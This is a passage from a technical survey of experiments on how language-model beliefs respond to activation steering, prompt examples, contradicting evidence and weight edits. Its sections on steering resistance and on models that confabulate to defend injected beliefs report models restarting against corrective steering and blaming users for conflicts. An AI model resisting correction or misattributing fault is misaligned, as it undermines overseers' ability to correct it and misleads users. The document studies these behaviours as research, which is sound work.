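Adding mv at that layer pushes the model towards Rome if the strength m is positive and towards Paris if it is negative. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) built a direction for philosophy this way, from eight sentences on topics such as consciousness and eight neutral ones such as "The package weighs two kilograms." The difference between the two averages was about 4% as long as a typical activation.

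A steering vector that works can be far larger than any change in activation the model produces by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a related kind of vector to make Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the change in activation that a proper prompt for the task typically caused. Vectors scaled to the length of that change had almost no effect.

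Useful steering strength also has an upper limit. The model normalises the residual stream before using it, so a very long vector makes everything else in the stream negligible, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that the output then stops depending on the prompt. Even at useful strengths, the effect varies between inputs, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds steering unreliable for many behaviours.

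### Steering and examples on one scale

Examples in the prompt also push a model towards a behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that the effects of examples and steering add up in a simple way.

They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements. Each statement fitted or contradicted one of five personas that the model doesn't normally adopt, three with harmful personality traits and two with nihilistic views. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched the persona. For each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 context lengths, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. This measures the model's own answers, whereas Cherukuri and Varshney judged their basin-based steering by a classifier's output.

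Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner that is unsure whether to answer as the persona:

log-odds = b + am + γNᵏ

Here b is the prior log-odds of the persona's answer, without examples or steering. Steering with strength m shifts the prior by am, and N examples add evidence of γNᵏ. The exponent k is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before. If the model updated ideally on independent examples, k would be 1, but earlier work found that language models' predictions improve as a power of the context length.

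If b = −6, γ = 0.75 and k = ½, the examples have to contribute 6 to bring the probability up to one half. That takes 64 examples, because 0.75 × √64 = 6. If steering adds 3, the examples only have to contribute the other 3, which takes 16.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 1% | 18% |
| 16 | 5% | 50% |
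| 36 | 18% | 82% |
| 64 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 82% | 99% |

In general, the model switches to the persona at

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/k)

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation by fitting a, b, γ and k for each persona with two or three neighbouring steering strengths left out at a time, then predicting the results at those strengths. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the actual ones. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The equation also worked for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

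The correlation of 0.98 is easy to achieve because the probability is close to 1 in much of the data, so any curve that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will correlate well. The equation also predicts the switching points well, which is harder. But the fit can't show that steering changes the prior in particular, because adding 3 to the prior gives the same answers as adding 3 through evidence. The questions also reveal which character the model is playing more than what it treats as true, and an entrenched fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower might respond differently.

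### Why a sudden switch does not imply an attractor

In the worked case, with 64 examples in the model's prompt, the probability goes from 5% to 95% as steering rises from −3 to +3. The equation contains no basins, although this change looks like a jump between them. As in the earlier example of Bayesian updating, the log-odds rise in a straight line and only the probability is S-shaped.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the log-odds changed roughly linearly with steering strength over a moderate range, whereas if each persona had its own basin, weak pushes should barely move the log-odds either. At larger strengths, the probability drifted towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained. This looks more like the model failing to process the question than moving to another stable state.

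The results are averages, so they don't rule out attractors. If each of the 100 prompts switched abruptly, but at a different steering strength, the average would still be a smooth curve. Bigelow and colleagues note that their equation fits averages better than raw data. Plotting the log-odds of single prompts against steering strength would show whether each prompt also changes smoothly.

To go further, a researcher could test for hysteresis by raising the steering strength step by step within one conversation, then lowering it again, and asking an equivalent question at each step. If beliefs behave like attractors, the answer should switch at a higher strength on the way up than on the way down. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis as the area between the outward and return curves. Its agents show hysteresis,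 but it comes from a slowly changing mood variable stored outside the language model.

The model's own answers complicate such a test because they stay in the prompt after the steering stops. In the worked case with 16 examples in the prompt, the unsteered probability is 5%. If the researcher applies steering worth +6 while the model answers another 48 questions, nearly all of its answers match the persona. When the steering stops, the prompt contains about 64 matching answers, and the probability is close to 50%. The steering has a lasting effect even though the equation has no attractors. Only the control described earlier, an unsteered conversation with the same text, would show whether a lasting effect comes from the text or from an attractor.

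A transformer can have two stable states under the same settings, at least in an artificial loop. Jones gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a fixed prompt and repeatedly fed the probability-weighted average of its predicted next tokens back in as its next input. For one combination of steering strength and sampling temperature, Jones proved that two cycles each attract nearby states, so the starting state can determine where the model ends up. Without the transformer's layers, the same loop is the modern Hopfield update. However, the cycles are repeated fragments of text and don't correspond to beliefs, and Jones notes that ordinary generation is a different system because the context grows.

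### What happens when the push stops

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression…*, report what looks like a strong pull back. They had Llama-3.1-8B play a terse nurse, then pushed it towards the persona of an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate by adding a vector at layer 24 or 28 as the model wrote. With their main method, the activation at the next token had moved back by 98–100% of the push, in nearly the opposite direction, which they describe as a restoring force.

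The architecture guarantees this result even if there is no attractor. Information moves only to later tokens and higher layers, so a push at layer 28 can affect layer 28 of the next token only by changing which token the model picks. The model computes the next token's activation at that layer afresh, without the push.

Shih and colleagues looked for a lasting effect within a single forward pass. They added a steering vector at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping the changes made by the layers in between. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. So the push had not created a new self-sustaining state in the earlier layers. This is only weak evidence against basins, because subtracting such a long vector is also a large push in the opposite direction and could knock the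 model out of a new basin.

The effect of steering can persist over many tokens after the steering stops. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steered along the output directions of single neurons and found that a switch from addition to multiplication mostly reverted once steering stopped, while a switch from English to Chinese usually persisted. Liu attributes the persistence to the text already written rather than to two stable states, because an unsteered model given a Chinese opening also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that output stays in the same language because of the words already written, not because of memory of the prompt. It also reports that Qwen models sometimes switched language by chance, mostly to Chinese, their dominant language.

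The stored results for earlier tokens could also carry the effect of steering forward. *VERS* (2026) tested this on 789 answers that a model had written while steered at every paragraph break. It ran the same text through the model with and without steering. Steering strongly affected the tokens right after a steered break, as intended, but the stored results barely affected the others. This is close to the comparison a hysteresis test needs, and it leaves the text as the main carrier. But paragraph breaks make up only about 3–5% of tokens, so steering every token could have a larger effect through the stored results.

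### Restarting an answer while still being steered

Large models sometimes return to the question while they are still being steered away from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. Their steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. They set the steering strength for each feature so that a judge model would give a first attempt about 30 out of 100.

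In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards the topic of body positions. It started to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

While being steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. McKenzie and colleagues use the term endogenous steering resistance for restarts that lead to a better answer, which occurred in 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

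McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. So the features contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. The effect on new questions is uncertain, because each group had fewer than 240 responses and successful restarts fell only from 12 (5.0%) to 9 (3.8%). Several of the features were also more active when the answer was on topic, so the set doesn't simply detect when an answer drifts off topic.

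### A restoring pull or a habit of checking?

These restarts could happen because the activations tend to return towards the original topic, or because the model has learned to check what it has written and start again when the text looks wrong.

To separate the effect of off-topic text from that of steering, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic opening of a steered answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for similar questions under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without steering, and continued steering makes recovery harder. Most of the unsteered answers did not restart, which weakens the case for calling the original topic an attractor in the loop where the model generates text and then conditions on it.

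Another experiment seems to favour a pull. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 cases of successful resistance and scored how relevant the text after the restart was. They compared it with two other kinds of steered text:

| Text written under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text beforehand | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

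They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery and something else must explain the rest. But they defined the 447 cases to include only restarts that improved the answer, and they did not select cases this way for the other two conditions. Since only about half of all restarts improve the answer, this selection could account for much of the remaining gap. A fairer test would generate new text after each restart and score all of it.

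Their other results are consistent with restarting being a learned habit. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of restarts made it restart more often but didn't raise the share of restarts that helped, so a model can learn the phrases of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself.

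Evidence from factual questions supports the same conclusion. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that a model contradicted when asked about them separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet answer correctly when asked where she was born. As it continued writing, Llama-3.1-8B retracted only 26% of these answers on one set of questions and 15% on another, and two other models retracted between 1.5% and 13%. If stored facts pulled the text back towards them, models should correct such answers often.

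Yang and Jia then built a steering vector from the difference between activations after correct and incorrect answers, and applied it only at the last token of the answer. Pushing the models to treat the answer as incorrect made them retract more than 70% of their answers, while the opposite push nearly eliminated retractions. Models pushed towards "incorrect" were also more likely to add details, such as the person's birthplace, before retracting. Adding these details looks like checking the answer, and it depends on whether the model treats the answer as wrong at that moment, even if it has the right fact stored.

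A habit of checking is therefore the better explanation for explicit restarts. A silent pull remains possible, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only restarts that the model announced. They tried using a judge model to score unannounced recoveries, but abandoned the measure because the judge gave high scores to responses that a human rater scored low. *VERS* offers some evidence against a silent pull, because the effect of steering on 120 maths problems did not fade between the start and the end of an answer.

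### Resistance to helpful steering

A model has no way to distinguish tampering with its activations from steering meant to make it more honest or safe. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could protect the model against tampering, but could equally block that steering.

They didn't test safety-related steering, and the rate there could be quite different. They chose concrete topics because a model can detect a drift into body positions more easily than a change in its tone. If off-topic text triggers the restarts, a correction that reads naturally should trigger fewer. Factual corrections may be riskier. When steering makes a model give a true answer that it treats as false, Yang and Jia's results suggest that the model may retract the answer a sentence later. Anyone who corrects a model by steering should therefore score whole responses, not just the first answer. They should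 also test with the system prompt used in deployment, since a single instruction to stay on track increased restarts fourfold.

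## Contradicting evidence in the context

Most people who try to correct a model object to its answer or give it a document that disagrees, rather than editing its weights or using steering vectors. Attractor networks and Bayesian reasoners both resist contradicting text more when the old belief is strong, so testing either account requires a measure of belief strength that predicts which beliefs will persist when contradicted.

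The obvious candidate is the model's confidence in its answer. But two equally confident beliefs can rest on very different amounts of evidence. An observer who has seen k heads in n tosses of a coin, and began with no idea of its bias, predicts heads on the next toss with probability

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises it to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

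### How many observations a belief is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this difference in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model a belief about a coin by listing tosses, stating only the counts, quoting a source's claim, or telling the model to assume a certain rate. In some models, they also set the belief by changing activations. They then added the same new tosses in every case and measured how far the model's prediction moved.

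Let π be the share of heads that the old belief rests on and κ the share of heads in m new tosses. Li and colleagues fitted

p = c + aπ + Sκ

where a measures how much of the old belief remains and S how strongly the new tosses move the prediction. The evidence weight of the belief is

w = m a / S

An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has a = 64/82 = 0.78 and S = 16/82 = 0.195. This gives w = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, the number of tosses the original belief was based on. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss after a list of 64, S was 0.36 and w was 17, which implies that a was about 0.38. Changing the new tosses from 25% to 75% heads moved its prediction by 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for the ideal observer. Because w is a ratio, it stays the same if a model shrinks all its predictions towards 50%.

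Confidence and evidence weight are both properties of an answer to a particular question, and a model's answers to different questions may not agree. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of coin tosses, its continuation followed a list of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74 but barely reacted to a quoted rate (0.01). When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, it followed the quoted rate (0.99) and barely reacted to the list (0.02), so the two answers hardly reflect one belief in the sense used here.

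### The same evidence in two forms

For an ideal observer, a list of 64 tosses and a sentence giving their counts are the same evidence. Across the nine models, the 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 observations when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarized. The table gives the weights for five of the models under two questions that should have the same answer.

| Model | Expected heads in 100 tosses: list | Expected heads in 100 tosses: summary | Chance of heads on next toss: list | Chance of heads on next toss: summary |
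|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64. It also mattered whether the evidence was a list or a summary. Li and colleagues paired lists and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate of the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far with the list as with the summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved equally far with both.

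The wording of the question can matter even more. After a source gave Llama-3.1-8B a rate for the coin, new tosses didn't change its answer when it was asked for the expected number of heads. When it was asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, it gave the same rate as much weight as 54 observations. In Qwen3-8B, the same change of question reduced the weight of a quoted rate from 288 observations to 10. If a belief were one stable state with one basin, it should resist new evidence equally under both questions. Each question could put the model in a different state, but then we couldn't predict the size of the basin from the belief alone.

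Li and colleagues propose that the models compute a belief's strength by attending back to the text, rather than by storing a count of the evidence. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they blocked everything after the record from attending to the first 48 of its 64 tosses. The last 16 tosses could still attend to the first 48, so a stored measure of strength could have survived. The record's weight fell to 29% of its original value, and its influence on the current prediction fell to 34%. Adding the average difference in activations between long and short records didn't make a short record weigh more either.

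Written reasoning can restore the weight of the evidence. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they treated 64 observations as worth 58 to 67, whether listed or summarized. The models followed the written total even when they had miscounted. Of the commercial models tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list. These models may have counted in a hidden reasoning step.

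Li and colleagues also made predictions before testing the three larger local models. They predicted that the question and the form of the evidence would affect how much weight a model gives the evidence, and this held in five of six cases. Their predictions about the direction and size of particular effects held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate. The general finding is therefore more reliable than any rule about which form a model will overweight. It also concerns beliefs formed from the prompt, whereas a model's belief about the Eiffel Tower comes from training. The model can't reread the source of that belief in the prompt, so the belief may resist contradicting evidence in a different way.

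### New evidence after steering

One experiment comes close to directly testing whether a belief returns to its earlier state after being pushed. Li and colleagues added a steering vector once, at the last few token positions of a record of 16 coin tosses. The vector pointed from records with mostly tails to records with mostly heads. The text then continued with either 16 new tosses or a passage of the same length about a town library.

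They measured the gap between runs steered towards heads and runs steered towards tails, and what fraction of it remained after each continuation. Both kinds of run received the same new tosses, so an ordinary shift towards heads or tails didn't affect the gap. For comparison, they did the same with real records that differed in their share of heads.

| Model | Steered, after 16 tosses | Real record, after 16 tosses | Steered, after library passage | Real record, after library passage |
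|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 12% | 42% | 156–166% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | at most 24% | 43% | 100–107% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34–61% | 29% | 59–60% | 80% |

In the two 8B models, sixteen tosses undid most of the steered belief, while the neutral library passage left it in place. The rereading account fits this result better than the obvious attractor explanations do, because the steered belief had no earlier tosses supporting it against the new ones. Neither attractor explanation fits. If the original belief were an attractor, the model should have drifted back towards it during the library passage. If steering had moved the model into a new basin, the new belief should have resisted the tosses at least as well as an unsteered one.

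The library result also shows that the effect of steering can persist after the steering stops, even when steering hasn't changed any text. In the 8B models, only the stored results for earlier tokens could have carried the effect across the passage. *VERS* found that these stored results carried little of the effect, but it tested steering at paragraph breaks, while the library experiment steered at the end of the evidence itself.

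Qwen3.8-27B is the exception. Three of every four of its layers pass a running state forward instead of looking back at each earlier token, so a belief could persist there apart from the text. But it is also a newer model, and the test could not be run on a comparable model without such layers, so the architecture may not be the reason. Its steered belief also faded during the library passage. Anyone who steers a model towards a correction should check whether the correction survives new evidence, because the immediate answer doesn't show this.

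### Confidence as a guide to resistance

Evidence weight can be measured only by giving the model new evidence. Confidence would be more convenient if it predicted the result.

A common measure of confidence is how often a model repeats its answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then added misleading context, such as six other AI agents naming the wrong person as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

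This shows that perfect agreement is a poor guide, but not that the model's underlying probability is irrelevant. Thirty correct answers in a row can't distinguish strong beliefs from very strong ones. A model with a 90.5% chance of being right on each attempt would pass this test one time in twenty, and a model with a 99.99% chance would almost always pass. If misleading context subtracts 4 from their log-odds of 2.3 and 9.2, their probabilities fall to 15% and 99.5%. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more frequent and hides more of the difference.

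Related facts say more about resistance. Xu and colleagues asked each model about a target fact and roughly eight neighbouring facts, such as other details of the same person's career. Their score is

score = p₀ × (p₁p₂…pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the frequency of correct answers to the target question and the other terms are the frequencies for its m neighbours. A model that is always right about the target and seven of eight neighbours, but right about the last one only 10% of the time, scores 0.75.

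They compared the top and bottom 35% of facts by this score, using only facts that the model had answered correctly every time. Across four models, a milder form of peer pressure lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points on the high-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 on the low-scoring ones. So facts that fit into a body of knowledge resist contradiction better, though still far from completely. This agrees with Dies and colleagues' finding that a claim's own probability does not fully predict its stability.

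When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reconsider its answer in these tests, accuracy in the low-scoring group rose from 70.8% to 83.5%, although the request gave no new evidence for the right answer. An attractor could produce this recovery. But asking a model to reconsider also suggests that its answer may be wrong, and the accuracy figures exclude refusals, so the prompt and the scoring may explain part of the recovery.

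Probabilities read directly from the model give a finer measure than repeated answers. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They stopped its written reasoning at various points and measured the probability of the move it would eventually make. They then added a sentence stating that the second most probable move was correct.

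| Probability of the eventual move | Cases that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. The model's preference was harder to change when it was more confident, but confidence below 0.95 offered little protection. To overturn a preference of 0.95, a sentence has to shift the odds by a factor of at least 19, which is a lot for an unsupported assertion. The model may have given the sentence so much weight because it appeared in the model's own reasoning.

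Part of the association also comes from timing, since models are usually more confident later in their reasoning. When Okcu and colleagues controlled for position in the reasoning, the correlation between confidence and switching weakened from −0.42 to −0.18. The experiment also measured moves, which can change without a change in belief. In a separate analysis, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its reports about its surroundings changed in only 14 of those cases.

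*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared facts with one stable answer to facts that have changed over time or are in dispute. In three models with about 7 billion parameters, context was most persuasive for the stable facts, even though one would expect models to be less sure of the changing facts and therefore easier to persuade about them. The uncertainty of the model's answers did not predict persuasion by itself. These results are hard to reconcile with any account in which more uncertainty simply means less resistance. They are also a problem for people who update models through retrieved documents, because changing facts most need updating.

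### Repeating a contradiction

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* reports that as an assertion is repeated, the model's internal predictions settle into stable regimes that depend on the question. In some regimes the answer changes, but in others no amount of repetition changes it. By contrast, enough repetition would eventually change any belief if each message counted as independent evidence.

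Attention can limit the effect of repeating an assertion even without attractors, so such a limit doesn't establish that attractors exist. Suppose each copy of an assertion has weight 1 in an attention head's average and the rest of the prompt has weight 10. With r copies, the assertion's share of the average is r/(r + 10). Ten copies give it half and 90 give it nine tenths, but it never reaches 1. If the answer wouldn't change even at a share of 1, more copies can't change it. A Bayesian reasoner would also discount repetition, since a person who says the same thing ten times has not provided ten pieces of evidence.

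A researcher could tell these accounts apart by letting the prediction settle, disturbing the activations and checking whether the prediction returns to the same regime. Settling as the number of copies increases does not show such a return, because each number of copies is a different prompt.

### How long a change lasts

A contradiction can also change what a model writes next, and so feed back into the model's own input.

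Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed the output of gpt-4o-mini back into its context for 30 steps. At one step, he inserted 5 to 400 tokens of text written to look like a natural continuation but lead elsewhere. He then clustered the texts by similarity and checked whether a run ended in the same cluster as a matching run without the insertion.

Inserting about 40 tokens was enough to make half of the pairs of runs end in different clusters. But 35% of pairs differed even when neither run had an insertion, because the model picks its words partly at random. Insertions raised that share by at most 32 percentage points. Any study that counts changed answers over a long conversation needs such a baseline.

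Kaplanski also measured whether runs moved immediately after the insertion and were still displaced at the end. The result depended on how much of the earlier text the loop kept.

| Text kept in the loop | Tokens inserted | Moved and ended outside the original cluster | Moved and stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | about 36% | about 16% |
| Everything | 400 | about 50% | below 50% |
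| Everything | 1,500 | 75–80% | about 50% |

When the loop keeps the full history, the inserted text stays in the context and continues to influence the run, so the persistence is not evidence of hysteresis. When memory is limited, the inserted text usually drops out before the end, and most runs are then no longer displaced. The loop's memory therefore explains much of the persistence. Repeating one passage also permanently moved fewer runs than joining different passages of similar total length (54–58% against 74–79%), which again suggests that repeated copies have less effect than separate pieces of evidence. However, the clusters capture topic and style, so a run can change cluster without any change in beliefs about the world.

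Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, measured belief more directly. They inserted misinformation into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT and, after each of about 50 sentences, asked the model whether the false claim was true. Their belief score was P(True)/[P(True) + P(False)]. In most runs, the score ended near 0 or 1.

They described the runs with a model that switches between three regimes: rejecting the claim, being unsure and accepting it. Within regime z, the activation changes by

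hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + V(M_z Vᵀhₜ + b_z) + noise

where V selects 40 directions in activation space, and M_z and b_z determine where the regime pulls the state. The fitted model correctly predicted whether a run would end up accepting the claim 88% of the time for Llama and 85% for Gemma. In the accepting regime, it pulled the state towards stronger acceptance.

Two peaks in a probability do not imply two basins. Suppose the log-odds of a false claim vary across runs in a single bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. The probability would then have two peaks, with about 64% of runs below 0.2 or above 0.8. The fitted pull is better evidence, but the misinformation remained in the context and may have caused the pull. Carson and Reisizadeh would need to remove the misinformation, or add evidence against it, to find out whether acceptance sustains itself.

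Models can also change their answers without anyone inserting false claims. Geng, Chen and colleagues questioned models before and after long conversations or reading tasks in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read political texts. In persuasion tests, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation got longer.

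Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift after reading, so the models were not simply updating on arguments about that question. They may have picked up the general outlook of a text and answered in keeping with it, much as the model in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments adopted a persona from examples in the prompt. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the task and did not test whether the shifts faded, so their results show how easily beliefs move but not whether there is hysteresis.

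Models can also keep relying on old information after a correction. The abstract of *AGM-Bench* reports that seven leading models often kept using retracted information when they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly. *Lost with a Map* (2026) traces this reliance to particular pieces of text by giving eight models an old value and then a new one, and hiding each mention in turn to see how the answer changed. Right after the update, the models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four depended about equally on both, and the other four depended more on the old one. Because this persistence comes from text that is still in view, deleting the old value may work better than adding a correction below it.

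### A model that defends the wrong request

The belief most resistant to contradicting evidence in these studies is about the conversation itself. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked models for a short poem on one topic while changing their activations to represent another. When told to quote the request, the models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Even when the prompt included a warning that named the true topic, only 3% of the poems were about that topic alone. Some models attributed the conflict between the two topics to a mistake or change of mind by the user.

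Ou injected this belief through the activations, without changing the weights or the prompt. The intervention stopped before the model began to answer, but its effect remained in the stored results for the prompt, which every later token could draw on. The belief also concerned what the user wanted, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would defend a false fact about the world in the same way.

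The timing of the contradiction may explain why these results differ from those for the steered coin beliefs. Ou put the warning in the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues added their tosses after the steered positions. In one model, Ou also injected instructions, such as writing in French, and tried correcting them later. Asking "Are you sure?" failed, but stating the true request restored the right output. There was only one example of each kind, and in its reasoning, the model treated the correction as a new request. The experiment shows that coherent reasoning can rest on a request the user never made, so a reviewer should compare the output with the original prompt.

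### A fair test of hysteresis

The natural way to look for hysteresis in a conversation is to present the same evidence in different orders, but order effects can be the opposite of hysteresis. Order effects are common. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same observations in several orders and found that the model could end in different states, while a standard statistical method always reached the same one.

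Suppose a model has no prior opinion on whether an invented landmark is in Paris or Rome. It reads ten independent pieces of evidence for Rome, then equally strong pieces for Paris. An ideal Bayesian is undecided after the tenth piece for Paris and switches at the eleventh. If the belief in Rome is an attractor state, the model should need more than eleven pieces to switch. But if each new piece reduces the earlier log-odds to 80% of their value before adding its own, the model switches at the third. In this last case, the order of the evidence matters a great deal, but the old belief is easier to change than it is for an ideal Bayesian.

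Li and colleagues found such discounting in three models. They showed the models 100 coin flips in which the share of heads changed halfway through, and the last 50 flips influenced the next prediction far more than the first 50. They also found that after 64 flips, another 16 had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's predictions when they continued on the same line, but a strong effect when they began on a new line. The test should therefore give every item the same format and its own line.

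A researcher must also measure how much evidence counts at each position in the context. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) has a suitable design, which places the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and fills the other places with identical neutral text. The researcher can use such measurements to predict where the model should switch if it merely adds up the evidence, weighted by position. Hysteresis would be resistance to switching beyond that prediction, both from Rome to Paris and from Paris to Rome.

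Testing the effect of the model's earlier answers requires comparing two versions of the experiment. In one, the model answers after every item and its answers stay in the conversation. In the other, the researcher asks the same questions in temporary copies of the conversation and discards the answers, so the main copy contains only the evidence. Telling the model to ignore its answers isn't enough, because old text can still influence it after an update. The table shows what each account predicts for the number of Paris items needed to reverse ten Rome items.

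| Account | Earlier answers removed | Earlier answers in view |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian updating | 11 | 11, or more if the model counts its answers as evidence |
| Discounting older evidence, as above | 3 | 3, or more if the model counts its answers as evidence |
| Attractor within the activations | more than 11, beyond any effect of position | more than 11 |
| Attractor in the loop of generated text | no extra resistance | more resistance than the answers provide as evidence |

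To interpret the last column, the researcher can vary how many earlier answers remain. If each answer adds a similar amount to the log-odds, the answers are acting as evidence. If the resistance jumps once the model has committed to Rome and then hardly depends on the number of answers, that supports the attractor account. Attributing the same answers to another speaker would show whether the model gives its own words special weight.

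Each order needs many runs because Kaplanski's loops often diverged without any push. It also needs at least two wordings of the final question, since the wording alone can change a belief's weight severalfold. The researcher should record log-odds as well as answers. The test can end with a neutral passage and a repeat of the question, to separate hysteresis from a delay. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* measures the area between the outward and return curves, which would give this test a single score. The score needs a sign because a language model that discounts old evidence would trace a loop in the reverse direction.

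## Editing one fact: which beliefs resist and which edits hold

Text in the prompt competes with a belief stored in the model's weights. An edit changes the weights, so the new claim is now the one that has to hold up when contradicted. The old belief may still be there and could return.

Slocum and colleagues tested how well edits hold by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility.

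| Grade | Facts | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. | Basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane and uses it to seal its own cracks. | Specialist knowledge |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. | News in the training data |
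| After cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days. | Nothing in the training data |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description specified details that the claim alone does not, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

### Three ways to implant the same fact

For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions the model reads before the conversation starts), each arguing for the false fact as convincingly as possible. Slocum and colleagues used the one that worked best.

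AlphaEdit resembles ROME, but it restricts the change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which it estimates from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia. The method replaces one short answer with another, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into many single-sentence edits. An edit about a 52–48% vote needed enough context for the model to connect it to Kansas, but too much context tied the edit to the wording of the whole sentence. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help. The results therefore show how AlphaEdit handles a detailed story, which it wasn't designed to do.

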